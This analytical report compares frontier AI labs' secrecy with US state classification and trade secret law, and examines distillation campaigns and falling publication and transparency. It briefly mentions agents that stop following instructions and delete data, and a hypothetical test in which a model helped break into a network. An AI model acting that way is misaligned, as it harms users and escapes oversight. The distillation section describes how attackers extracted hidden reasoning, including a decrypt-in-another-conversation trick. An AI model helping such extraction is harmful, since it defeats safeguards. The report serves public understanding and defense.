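# Are frontier AI labs converging on classification-like secrecy?

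## What would count as a classification-like regime?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Like other technology companies, they keep part of their work secret. In recent years they have published less of it, restricted which employees can access the most valuable files, and begun to screen employees for espionage risk. The US government has run a classified test of frontier models since June 2026, and for about two weeks it barred foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's models. Whether these measures are comparable to the way governments handle state secrets depends on what state secrecy consists of, which is more a matter of law than of physical security.

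A lab's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, but a rival can't work out the same numbers independently, so a thief needs the files. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, can leak without anyone copying files, because a researcher can remember them and a competitor can discover them independently. Training data shares features with both, since much of it may come from the public web but the lab does its own selecting and cleaning.

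Labs also hold information about their models' behavior and about themselves, including evaluation results, incidents and plans. Evaluation results show what a model can do, including in fields such as hacking, where the details might help an attacker. Incidents are occasions when a model, an employee or an intruder did something the lab did not intend. Plans cover future models, computing purchases and release dates. A lab has a commercial reason to hide its plans and a security reason to hide some evaluation results. It may want to hide an incident only to avoid embarrassment, which the law treats differently from commercial and security reasons.

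### State classification

Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret, with access limited to vetted people and penalties for disclosure. In the United States, the president sets almost all the rules. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, for which Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Barack Obama signed the current presidential rules, *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, oversees the system, and its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) still lists the 2009 order as the governing one.

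Under the order, four conditions must hold before anyone can classify a piece of information:

- The person doing it has "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret in the first place.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or had someone produce it, which leaves most purely private research outside the order.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. They include weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
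- The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

An official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified.

Few people hold this authority. The president and vice president have it, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing. For fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported to the Information Security Oversight Office a total of 1,661 delegations: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. Everyone else who classifies information does so "derivatively", by summarizing or extracting from a classified document and carrying its markings into the new one. Nearly all classification is derivative. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide counts.

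The three levels are defined by the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause to national security: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official who is unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower one.

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information. To see a particular file, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the information. Under the order, the executive branch judges that need, and the work must be a lawful government function. Some material is also held in a compartment, which is open only to people on a named list. The order calls compartments "special access programs". Unless the president authorizes otherwise, only the heads of the State, Defense, Energy, Homeland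 Security and Justice departments, the director of national intelligence, and their principal deputies may create one. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules will not protect it, and they must review each program every year.

The person who classifies a document marks it with the classification level, the reason, their identity and agency, and which portions are secret. They also mark a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The default is ten years, but the classifier can set up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to require it. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years, although agencies can get exemptions that run to 50 or 75 years. A few subjects, such as the identities of human sources, get longer protection from the start. If a newspaper prints a classified fact, it remains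 classified, and the people who hold it officially must go on protecting it.

The order's penalties are administrative: reprimand, suspension without pay, removal, and loss of access. They apply to contractors as well as government employees, including officials who classify something improperly. Prison sentences come from separate criminal statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917.

The order also limits officials' power to classify information. They may not use classification to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People with authorized access can challenge a classification they think is improper and appeal to an interagency panel, and members of the public can request a review of a specific document. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify wrongly classified information, subject to appeal to the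 president.

These checks are weaker in practice than on paper, and all the bodies just mentioned sit inside the executive branch. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides that tell agency staff what to classify and found faults in eight. The Public Interest Declassification Board objects in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that important records of the 9/11 Commission remain classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's stated wishes. Senior officials also have wide discretion. The order lets the director of national intelligence declassify intelligence material after consulting the agency it came from. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported that the president described the acting director's authority in much looser terms.

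### Trade secrecy

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The federal definition, in govinfo's *Title 18*, the official text of the US criminal code, covers almost any technical or commercial information, including methods, designs and code. No official grants the status, and the owner does not have to register or label anything. Information is a trade secret if it meets the definition, and often nobody examines whether it does until a dispute reaches court.

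Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners the right to sue in federal court. The law, as reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization, sets a maximum of ten years in prison for theft. The maximum rises to 15 years, with a fine of up to $5 million, for a person who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An owner who sues can obtain an injunction and damages, plus a further award of up to twice the damages if the taking was willful and malicious. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the taking or should have.

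Trade secret law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of confidentiality. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so a rival that works out the same training technique has no obligation to the first lab and may publish it. The first lab may also publish the technique, license it or show it to a partner. Once the technique is generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, whereas a classified document remains classified even after it leaks.

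Federal law also limits a company's power to silence its staff. A person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that does not cannot collect extra damages or attorney fees from an employee it failed to inform.

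A trade secret must derive economic value from being unknown to others who could profit from it. Weights and algorithmic secrets fit this definition easily, but incidents fit it less well because knowing about an embarrassing failure may be of no use to a competitor. A lab that wants to keep such a failure quiet probably has to rely on its employment contracts instead.

### The features to compare

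A cleared defense contractor, a private company that does secret work for the government, is subject to both classification law and trade secret law. Its facility clearance, also called an "entity eligibility determination", is the government's decision that the company may hold or use classified information. Its employees still need their own clearances. The responsible agency decides what is secret in the government's work, and the contractor's staff follow the agency's guides and copy its markings. If they produce something new that seems to need classification, they must protect it and promptly send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The company still controls its own trade secrets and may use or disclose them as it chooses.

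Export controls, a separate body of law, require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad, whether or not they are secret. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country.

This report compares the regimes on eight features: who designates the secret, the legal basis, how a person gains access, the use of compartments, the penalties, whether the holder may disclose at will, expiry and review, and outside oversight.

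| Feature | Trade secrecy | Cleared contractors | State classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the secret | The owner, without any formal act | The government agency; contractor staff carry its markings forward | The president, the vice president, or an official with written authority |
| Legal basis | Federal and state trade secret law, plus employment contracts | The classification order, a separate order on industrial security (12829), and the government contract | Executive Order 13526; the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear weapons information |
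| How a person gains access | The company decides, usually with a nondisclosure agreement | The company needs a facility clearance; the person needs a clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know | Clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know |
| Compartments | Optional, on the company's own terms | The government decides on them and the company applies them | Special access programs, which only a handful of senior officials may create |
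| Penalties | Injunctions and damages; up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if it is meant to benefit a foreign government | Loss of access and other sanctions under the order; criminal prosecution | Reprimand, suspension, removal or loss of access; criminal prosecution |
| May the holder disclose at will? | Yes, if the holder is the owner | Not the government's secrets; its own trade secrets, yes | No; an official with declassification authority must release it |
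| Expiry and review | No fixed term; protection lasts while the secret does | Follows the government's dates | A set date, by default 10 years and at most 25 for most information; automatic declassification of historical records, with exemptions |
| Outside oversight | No standing overseer; courts, once someone sues or prosecutes | The government agency and the Information Security Oversight Office | The Information Security Oversight Office and an interagency appeals panel, both within the executive branch |

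The penalties row distinguishes the regimes less than one might expect, because an engineer who takes a lab's methods to a foreign government can face a long prison sentence even if no official ever classified them.

### One training method, three regimes

Suppose ten researchers at a lab find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, and the idea fits on a page.

A lab has little to file to protect its method as a trade secret. Its reasonable measures are to keep the code in a restricted repository, tell the ten researchers not to discuss it, and rely on the agreements they signed when they joined. Information that an employee has memorized can also qualify as a trade secret, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states. If one of the ten takes a job at a rival, the lab can sue to stop her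 from using the method there. Under the federal statute, it cannot obtain an order that keeps her from taking the job, and any conditions a judge places on her employment must rest on evidence that she threatens to misappropriate the secret, "not merely on the information the person knows", in the text on govinfo. If the rival's own team finds the method six months later, the first lab has no claim. If the first lab's chief executive decides that a published paper would help with recruiting, the lab can give up the secret that same day by publishing.

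Now suppose the ten found the method while working on a secret contract for the Defense Department. The department's classification guide may already cover such methods, in which case the researchers mark their notes accordingly. If it doesn't, and one of them believes the method needs classification, the lab protects the page and sends it to the department. If the department classifies the method, even the researchers who invented it need a clearance and a need-to-know. Colleagues without both cannot see the page, however useful they are to the work, and neither the chief executive nor the researchers can publish the method. If the department decides not to classify it, the secrecy order ends and the lab goes back to protecting a trade secret, subject to any restrictions in the contract.

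In the last version, the ten work for a government agency. An official with original classification authority must decide whether the page qualifies for classification. Basic research with no clear relation to national security does not qualify, and a general method for saving computation might well be excluded for that reason. If the official can describe the damage that disclosure would do, the page might be marked Secret, with the reason, the official's name and a declassification date ten years away. If one of the ten thinks the decision is wrong, she can challenge it and the agency must protect her from retribution, but she cannot publish the page herself. A private lab's announcement of the same discovery the following spring would not automatically declassify the page, although an official may then conclude that it no longer meets the standard and release it.

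All three versions could have the same locked room and the same ten names on the access list. They differ in who had the power to put the page in the room and who may take it out.

### Why strict security is not enough

A lab does not come to resemble a classifying government merely by tightening its security. Trade secret law requires a company to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and sets no upper limit on those measures. A company could store its weights on machines without an internet connection, search employees at the door, divide every project into compartments and investigate its staff's foreign contacts. If anything, this would strengthen its trade secret claim, since its protective measures would be harder to fault in court. Banks and chipmakers guard some of their information closely, but that does not make it a state secret.

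Classification is a legal status that obliges people to apply security measures, so a document can be classified even when it is carelessly guarded. Under the order, information keeps its classification level even if someone has left off other required markings, and even after a leak.

Government interest in a lab's security does not make the lab's information classified either. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 presidential directive that tells agencies to help guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. An agency can warn a company about spies or help keep them out without classifying the company's files, and the company remains free to publish what the agency helped protect.

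A more telling test is whether the lab's chief executive could lawfully release the secret tomorrow without asking anyone. If so, the lab is practicing trade secrecy, however strict its security. Needing an official's approval moves the lab toward the contractor's position, at least for that piece of information. The test is limited because a government can also take over a single decision, such as which foreigners may use a model, and leave the company free in everything else. In such a case, each of the eight features has to be checked, and the answer may differ between a lab's weights and its evaluation results.

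A company may also copy only part of the classification system. Need-to-know rules and compartments are easy to copy, and a company has good reasons to do so. It has much less reason to adopt the system's limits on secrecy, such as the expiry date, the appeals panel and the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment. Those limits work badly in government, as the faulty guides and the 9/11 records suggest, but outsiders can still invoke them. A historian can ask an agency to review a classified memo and can appeal a refusal, while trade secret law provides no way to request a lab's incident log.

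## From whom are the labs keeping secrets?

A lab that withholds something usually wants to keep it from a competitor, a foreign state or the public. Each gives the lab a different reason for secrecy, and those reasons stop applying at different times. The labs' own statements are the obvious source for these reasons, though a company tends to give its most respectable reason first.

OpenAI has a long record of such statements. At its founding in 2015 it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it released its first language model openly, as Björkegren recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research became more important. The charter gave no commercial reason for publishing less, but in the *GPT-4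 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

Björkegren notes that some observers pointed out that the secrecy arrived just as the models became economically useful. That timing fits a safety motive about as well as a commercial one, because the models were also becoming more capable of harm over the same years.

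### Competitors

Labs hide information that would save their competitors time or money, mainly training methods and capabilities research. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Anthropic said in early 2024 that it still published all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons. Labs protect this information mostly by not publishing it and by requiring staff to keep it confidential.

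Selling access to a model also gives rivals a way to learn from it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a rival with an account can do it too. The most useful material for the rival is often the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers.

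When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it chose not to show users the raw chain of thought. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation, which lists "competitive advantage", user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning among the factors. OpenAI also did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought", which Willison takes to mean that the model should be able to reason about the company's rules without exposing steps that might break them. OpenAI therefore wanted to keep the chain of thought from both competitors and its own customers.

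By 2026 the labs were describing large-scale copying of their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields training data even when the real reasoning is hidden. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month in a memo to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

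This is less clearly theft than the labs' language suggests. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic said the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, so it may not help the labs much here, though a court might judge the use of thousands of fake accounts more harshly.

Labs no longer have a competitive reason to keep a method secret once rivals have it or a better one has replaced it. This can happen quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

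### Foreign states

The second reason for secrecy is that a hostile government could use a model for espionage, cyberattacks or weapons. This gives labs reason to protect weights, methods that stretch a limited supply of chips, and the details of dangerous capabilities. A lab may also withhold the product itself. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, citing national security. The company argues that a distilled copy of a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign labs can pass such copies to military and intelligence services.

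Preventing distillation has become a prominent justification for hiding reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents distillation as a safety issue with national security implications. Its evidence is an internal study, summarized in Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Models that OpenAI trained on exact reasoning traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than models trained on summaries, and the advantage persisted after further training.

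The study gives the safety argument some support, since hacking skill does seem to transfer through the traces. But it supports the 2024 argument from competitive advantage equally well, because a trace that makes a copy better at hacking probably also makes it better at ordinary programming, the skill a rival would sell.

US agencies have adopted the foreign-state argument. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on September 8, 2026. The agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development strategy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai instead attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source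 models. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company like Moonshot is a commercial rival whether or not it also serves the Chinese state. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also linked distillation to the national interest in July 2026, when he called AI a priority for "national competitiveness" in a briefing about distillation, according to Semafor.

A security reason for secrecy no longer applies once the foreign state has an equivalent capability, or once the lab has fixed the weakness that secrecy protected. An attack on OpenAI in July 2026 is an example of the second case. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it into plain text. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the operation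 on July 28. OpenAI fixed the bug, and on September 30 it described the attack in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

OpenAI refused to tell Johnson more, "for security reasons". That is a fair reason to withhold the technical details, because OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and those companies may have needed time to fix it. But OpenAI also published no evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of the attack, and security is a weaker reason for that omission. Anthropic had at least outlined its own case against Moonshot in February, saying that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

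### The public

Labs say less about keeping information from the public, including customers, academics, journalists and voters. Some of the possible reasons are good. Criminals can use working instructions for misuse as easily as spies can, usage records contain private information, and early results may be wrong. Each reason stops applying once the lab has fixed the flaw that allows the misuse, removed the personal details or checked the results.

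The other reason for secrecy is that a finding would embarrass the company, expose it to lawsuits or invite regulation. A lab is unlikely to give this reason openly. Without a leak, a court order or a disclosure law, nothing in particular ends this kind of secrecy, and the company may have as much to lose from the finding in five years as it does today.

### Four secrets, three targets

The strength of a lab's case for secrecy depends on what it is keeping secret and from whom. The lab might hold, for example, the weights of its newest model, a method that halves the cost of training, a safety test in which the model helped a tester break into a network, and a study finding that customers who adopted the model hired fewer junior staff.

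| Item | Competitors | Foreign states | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong. A rival could run the model without paying to train it, until equally good weights are freely available | Strong. A state could strip out the safeguards and use the model for attacks, until it has an equal of its own | Strong. Criminals could misuse the model, and nobody can recall a published copy |
| Training method | Strong, until rivals find it or a better one | Fairly strong. It gets more out of scarce chips | Weak in itself, but publishing it would also inform the other two |
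| Failed safety test | Weak. A rival may gloat, but its safety team could use the warning | Strong for the prompts that worked, until the lab fixes the flaw; weak for the bare result | The same for the prompts; for the bare result, mainly embarrassment or legal risk |
| Finding about job losses | Weak. It does not help anyone build a model | Weak. It gives a spy no capability | Reputation and politics, once the lab has checked the result and protected customers' privacy |

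A sound reason for keeping one kind of information from one group does not justify withholding other information or excluding other groups. Fear of spies is a good argument for guarding the weights, but it cannot explain why the lab would withhold the hiring study, which would not help a foreign intelligence service run or copy the model. Competitors might want the customer records behind the study, which is a reason to withhold the records and publish the averages.

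The failed test should be divided in the same way. The lab has a good reason to hide the prompts that made the model misbehave, which fill perhaps a page. It needs a separate reason to hide the rest of the test, including the fact that the model failed.

### Spillover

A lab often cannot hide something from one target without hiding it from others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the labs share safety and security information, explains why in *Adversarial Distillation*. Companies with reasoning models typically don't show users the full reasoning, and distillers try to extract it with requests that an innocent user could also make. A physics student might ask a model to explain its reasoning on a hard problem, and so might a company that wants to train on ten thousand such explanations.

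OpenAI has made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. In its own automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Webindia123. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of the defenses. Classifiers check whether the model has put its reasoning in what it sends to outside tools. If a user edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it.

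O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning hurts honest customers, who pay for it. When a model works on its own for a long time, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. A customer who cannot see the reasoning may find out only after the model has deleted something. O'Shei accepts that a chain of thought is not always reliable, which limits the objection. OpenAI's study suggests that summaries could be a compromise, since they produced weaker copies than exact traces did. A customer with a good summary might still notice that an agent had gone wrong, though summaries can leave out the step that mattered.

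Secrecy aimed at competitors also hurts academics. Josh Albrecht, then chief technology officer of the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti in 2024 that the lack of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations". When the labs stopped publishing methods that rivals could use, they also cut off academics who had been reading the same papers, whether or not they meant to.

Spillover can also be convenient for a lab. A security measure may hide something the lab doesn't want the public to know, and nobody at the company has to decide to keep it from the public or defend doing so.

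### Finding the real target

Measures aimed at different groups have overlapping effects, so it is often hard to tell from the measure alone whom the lab had in mind. A better clue is whether the lab would share the item under a confidentiality agreement with a regulator, a rival's safety team or an academic.

If a lab is keeping secrets from competitors, it should be willing to brief a regulator and perhaps a trusted academic, but not a rival. OpenAI took roughly this position in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which said the company planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. A lab worried about a foreign state may be glad to share information with a rival. OpenAI gave the Frontier Model Forum information about the July attack but refused to tell the press more, and Anthropic shares technical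 signs of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The labs' willingness to share this information with domestic rivals supports their claim that, on these matters, they are worried about someone else.

If the lab would refuse all three recipients, even with secure handling, that suggests it is keeping the secret from the public. The inference isn't certain, because a regulator can fine the company or may have to release its records, and an academic may later take a job at a competitor. Weights are a special case. Every additional copy is another one that could be stolen, so a lab might reasonably let an inspector test a model on the lab's own machines but refuse to hand over the file.

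The terms of the agreement matter too. A lab might be willing to show its hiring study to an economist who promised never to mention the result. That would rule out competitors and spies as the concern, but the public still wouldn't know the result. An offer that let the economist publish the conclusion and kept only the customer data confidential would be more revealing.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

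The hiring study has a real counterpart at OpenAI, where the economics researcher Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported the message from unnamed sources, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes WIRED's account. At least one other member of the team had left. Some of WIRED's sources said the company had become more cautious about publishing work on downsides such as job displacement, and preferred favorable results, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

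Earlier, in October 2024, Miles Brundage left OpenAI, where he led a policy research team, and said it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its economic research group, Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal message, writing that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading actor in AI, and not only a research institution, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

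As reported, Kwon did not mention competitors or foreign states. The reply can be read as a promise to accompany bad news with remedies, or as a reason to withhold bad news until the company has a remedy. Friedlander addressed how much research the company does, but the complaint was about which results it publishes.

OpenAI has since published a good deal about work. In April 2026 it released *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, a framework that identifies which of 921 occupations face a risk of automation, so it is hard to argue that the company will not discuss job losses at all. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) suggested that jobs could broaden as people use AI for tasks outside their usual roles. OpenAI filed both under "Global Affairs", which fits Cunningham's description of research used as advocacy, although the label is weak evidence. A November study with the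 freelance marketplace Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, reported shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

The strongest point in OpenAI's favor is that, with *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), it gave outside researchers figures on 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. Researchers can compare these figures with other economic indicators and reach conclusions the company may not like. But OpenAI chose which data to release, and researchers cannot tell from usage figures alone whether an employer cut jobs.

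These publications don't show what the team wrote but did not publish. Economists abandon papers for ordinary reasons, such as weak data, and a disappointed author may see suppression where a manager saw a poor draft. An independent economist could check for suppression by comparing the quality and conclusions of the shelved drafts, with customer details removed, to those of the published papers. If the unfavorable drafts were as sound as the favorable papers, neither competition nor espionage would explain why the lab shelved them.

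## How much have the labs stopped publishing?

The dispute over OpenAI's economics papers concerns one team's drafts, but the loss to the technical literature is much larger. Outsiders can at least try to measure that loss because AI companies used to publish their main results routinely. Semafor reported in 2024 that big technology companies had attracted academics with larger salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing, and that universities had then built on their published work.

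### From the transformer to the embargo

The best-known product of that arrangement is the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers described it in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, in enough detail for others to rebuild it. OpenAI did so for its GPT models, whose T stands for "transformer".

OpenAI made a well-known exception in February 2019, when it published the method behind its language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described the model, the data and the computation used to train it, although the company sold access to GPT-3 and never released the weights.

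OpenAI ended that practice with its GPT-4 report of March 2023, which left out these details. Google gave the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May 2023. By early 2024, according to Semafor, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing research.

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had toughened its vetting of papers and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones. One DeepMind researcher doubted the company would release the transformer paper today. Another employee said the company had stopped a paper that made Gemini, Google's model, look less capable or less safe than its rivals. Competitors would have learned little from such a paper about how to build a model, so if the account is right, the vetting protected Google's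 reputation as well as its methods. DeepMind told the newspaper that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Other companies have described their policies only in general terms. In 2024, for example, Anthropic distinguished safety research from capabilities findings. Meta had built much of its reputation among researchers on open releases, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced.

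### Counting papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", then added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

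They found "some evidence" of a broad decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest two causes: the deliberate holding back that the Financial Times described, and DeepMind's change from a pure research lab to one that builds the Gemini product, which presumably left its staff less time for papers.

The fall is hard to interpret because counts also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have commercial chatbots to protect. A shared cause, such as delays in the catalogue or a change in the words researchers use in their abstracts, may have lowered the counts for both universities and companies. DeepMind's count still fell further than the universities' did, so a shared cause probably doesn't explain all of its decline.

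The count could exaggerate DeepMind's fall for two reasons. It includes posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from DeepMind's, so it misses any result that DeepMind published as a blog post instead of a paper. An embargo also lowers the count temporarily. If a lab starts delaying papers by six months, some of that year's papers come out the next year, and the annual total falls even if the lab eventually publishes them all. The data end in March 2025, too early to show whether DeepMind later published the missing papers.

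Even so, a real fall at DeepMind would reduce the volume of published research more than one at its rivals. Strauss and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with 969 papers over the whole period after adjusting for authorship, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. OpenAI never published many papers, but they averaged 278 citations, compared with 22 for papers from the universities. A count of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a lab is withholding, because one unpublished OpenAI paper might have mattered more than dozens of others.

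A paper count can also miss public work. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, and Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex. A low count of journal and conference papers may mean that a company is hiding its work or that it has stopped submitting to journals.

### Scoring disclosure

Counting papers also misses facts that a company never writes up. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers began in 2023, checks directly whether companies disclose such facts. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose the amount of computation used in the final training run and whether they disclose their five largest sources of licensed data.

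The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of the decline, however, comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding questions about the model's cost and the company's organization chart and asking for more detail about how companies acquire their data. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got 14.

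The way the researchers gathered information changed as well. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of that year's rise. In 2025 some companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report, and the researchers had to search for the information themselves. A company could therefore lose points because it did not submit a report.

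The scores of individual companies are better evidence than the average. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral lost 37 points. Harder questions alone would not obviously produce such uneven losses. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. Every company in an edition faces the same questions, so the new indicators alone cannot explain why these two fell behind the others, though some questions may suit certain companies better. Both companies submitted reports, so they did not fall in the ranking because they failed to take part.

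Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train its flagship model, along with the energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its flagship, even though its overall transparency score had more than doubled since 2023.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most opaque about training data, training compute, how customers use the models, and how the models affect the economy.

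When a lab doesn't disclose how much computation it used to train a model, others have to estimate it. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. That would make GPT-5 the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI had not published the two figures needed to confirm this.

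### What the labs still publish

The labs now publish more about their safety tests than they did when they were open about their methods. Much of this information appears in system cards, the documents labs release with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count, so a lab that wrote longer cards and fewer papers would appear in their data only as publishing less.

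Secrecy about training makes published test results harder to trust. If a test's questions also appeared in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. The GPT-3 paper devoted a section to measuring this overlap. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that no company disclosed it adequately, and outsiders cannot measure it without the data. Companies also gave too little detail for others to repeat many of their evaluations. System cards report many results, but readers have to take much of what they report on trust.

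The companies also still publish safety research. It made up 16% of their generative AI papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities did. Most of this work is about models before release, either testing them or training them to behave as intended.

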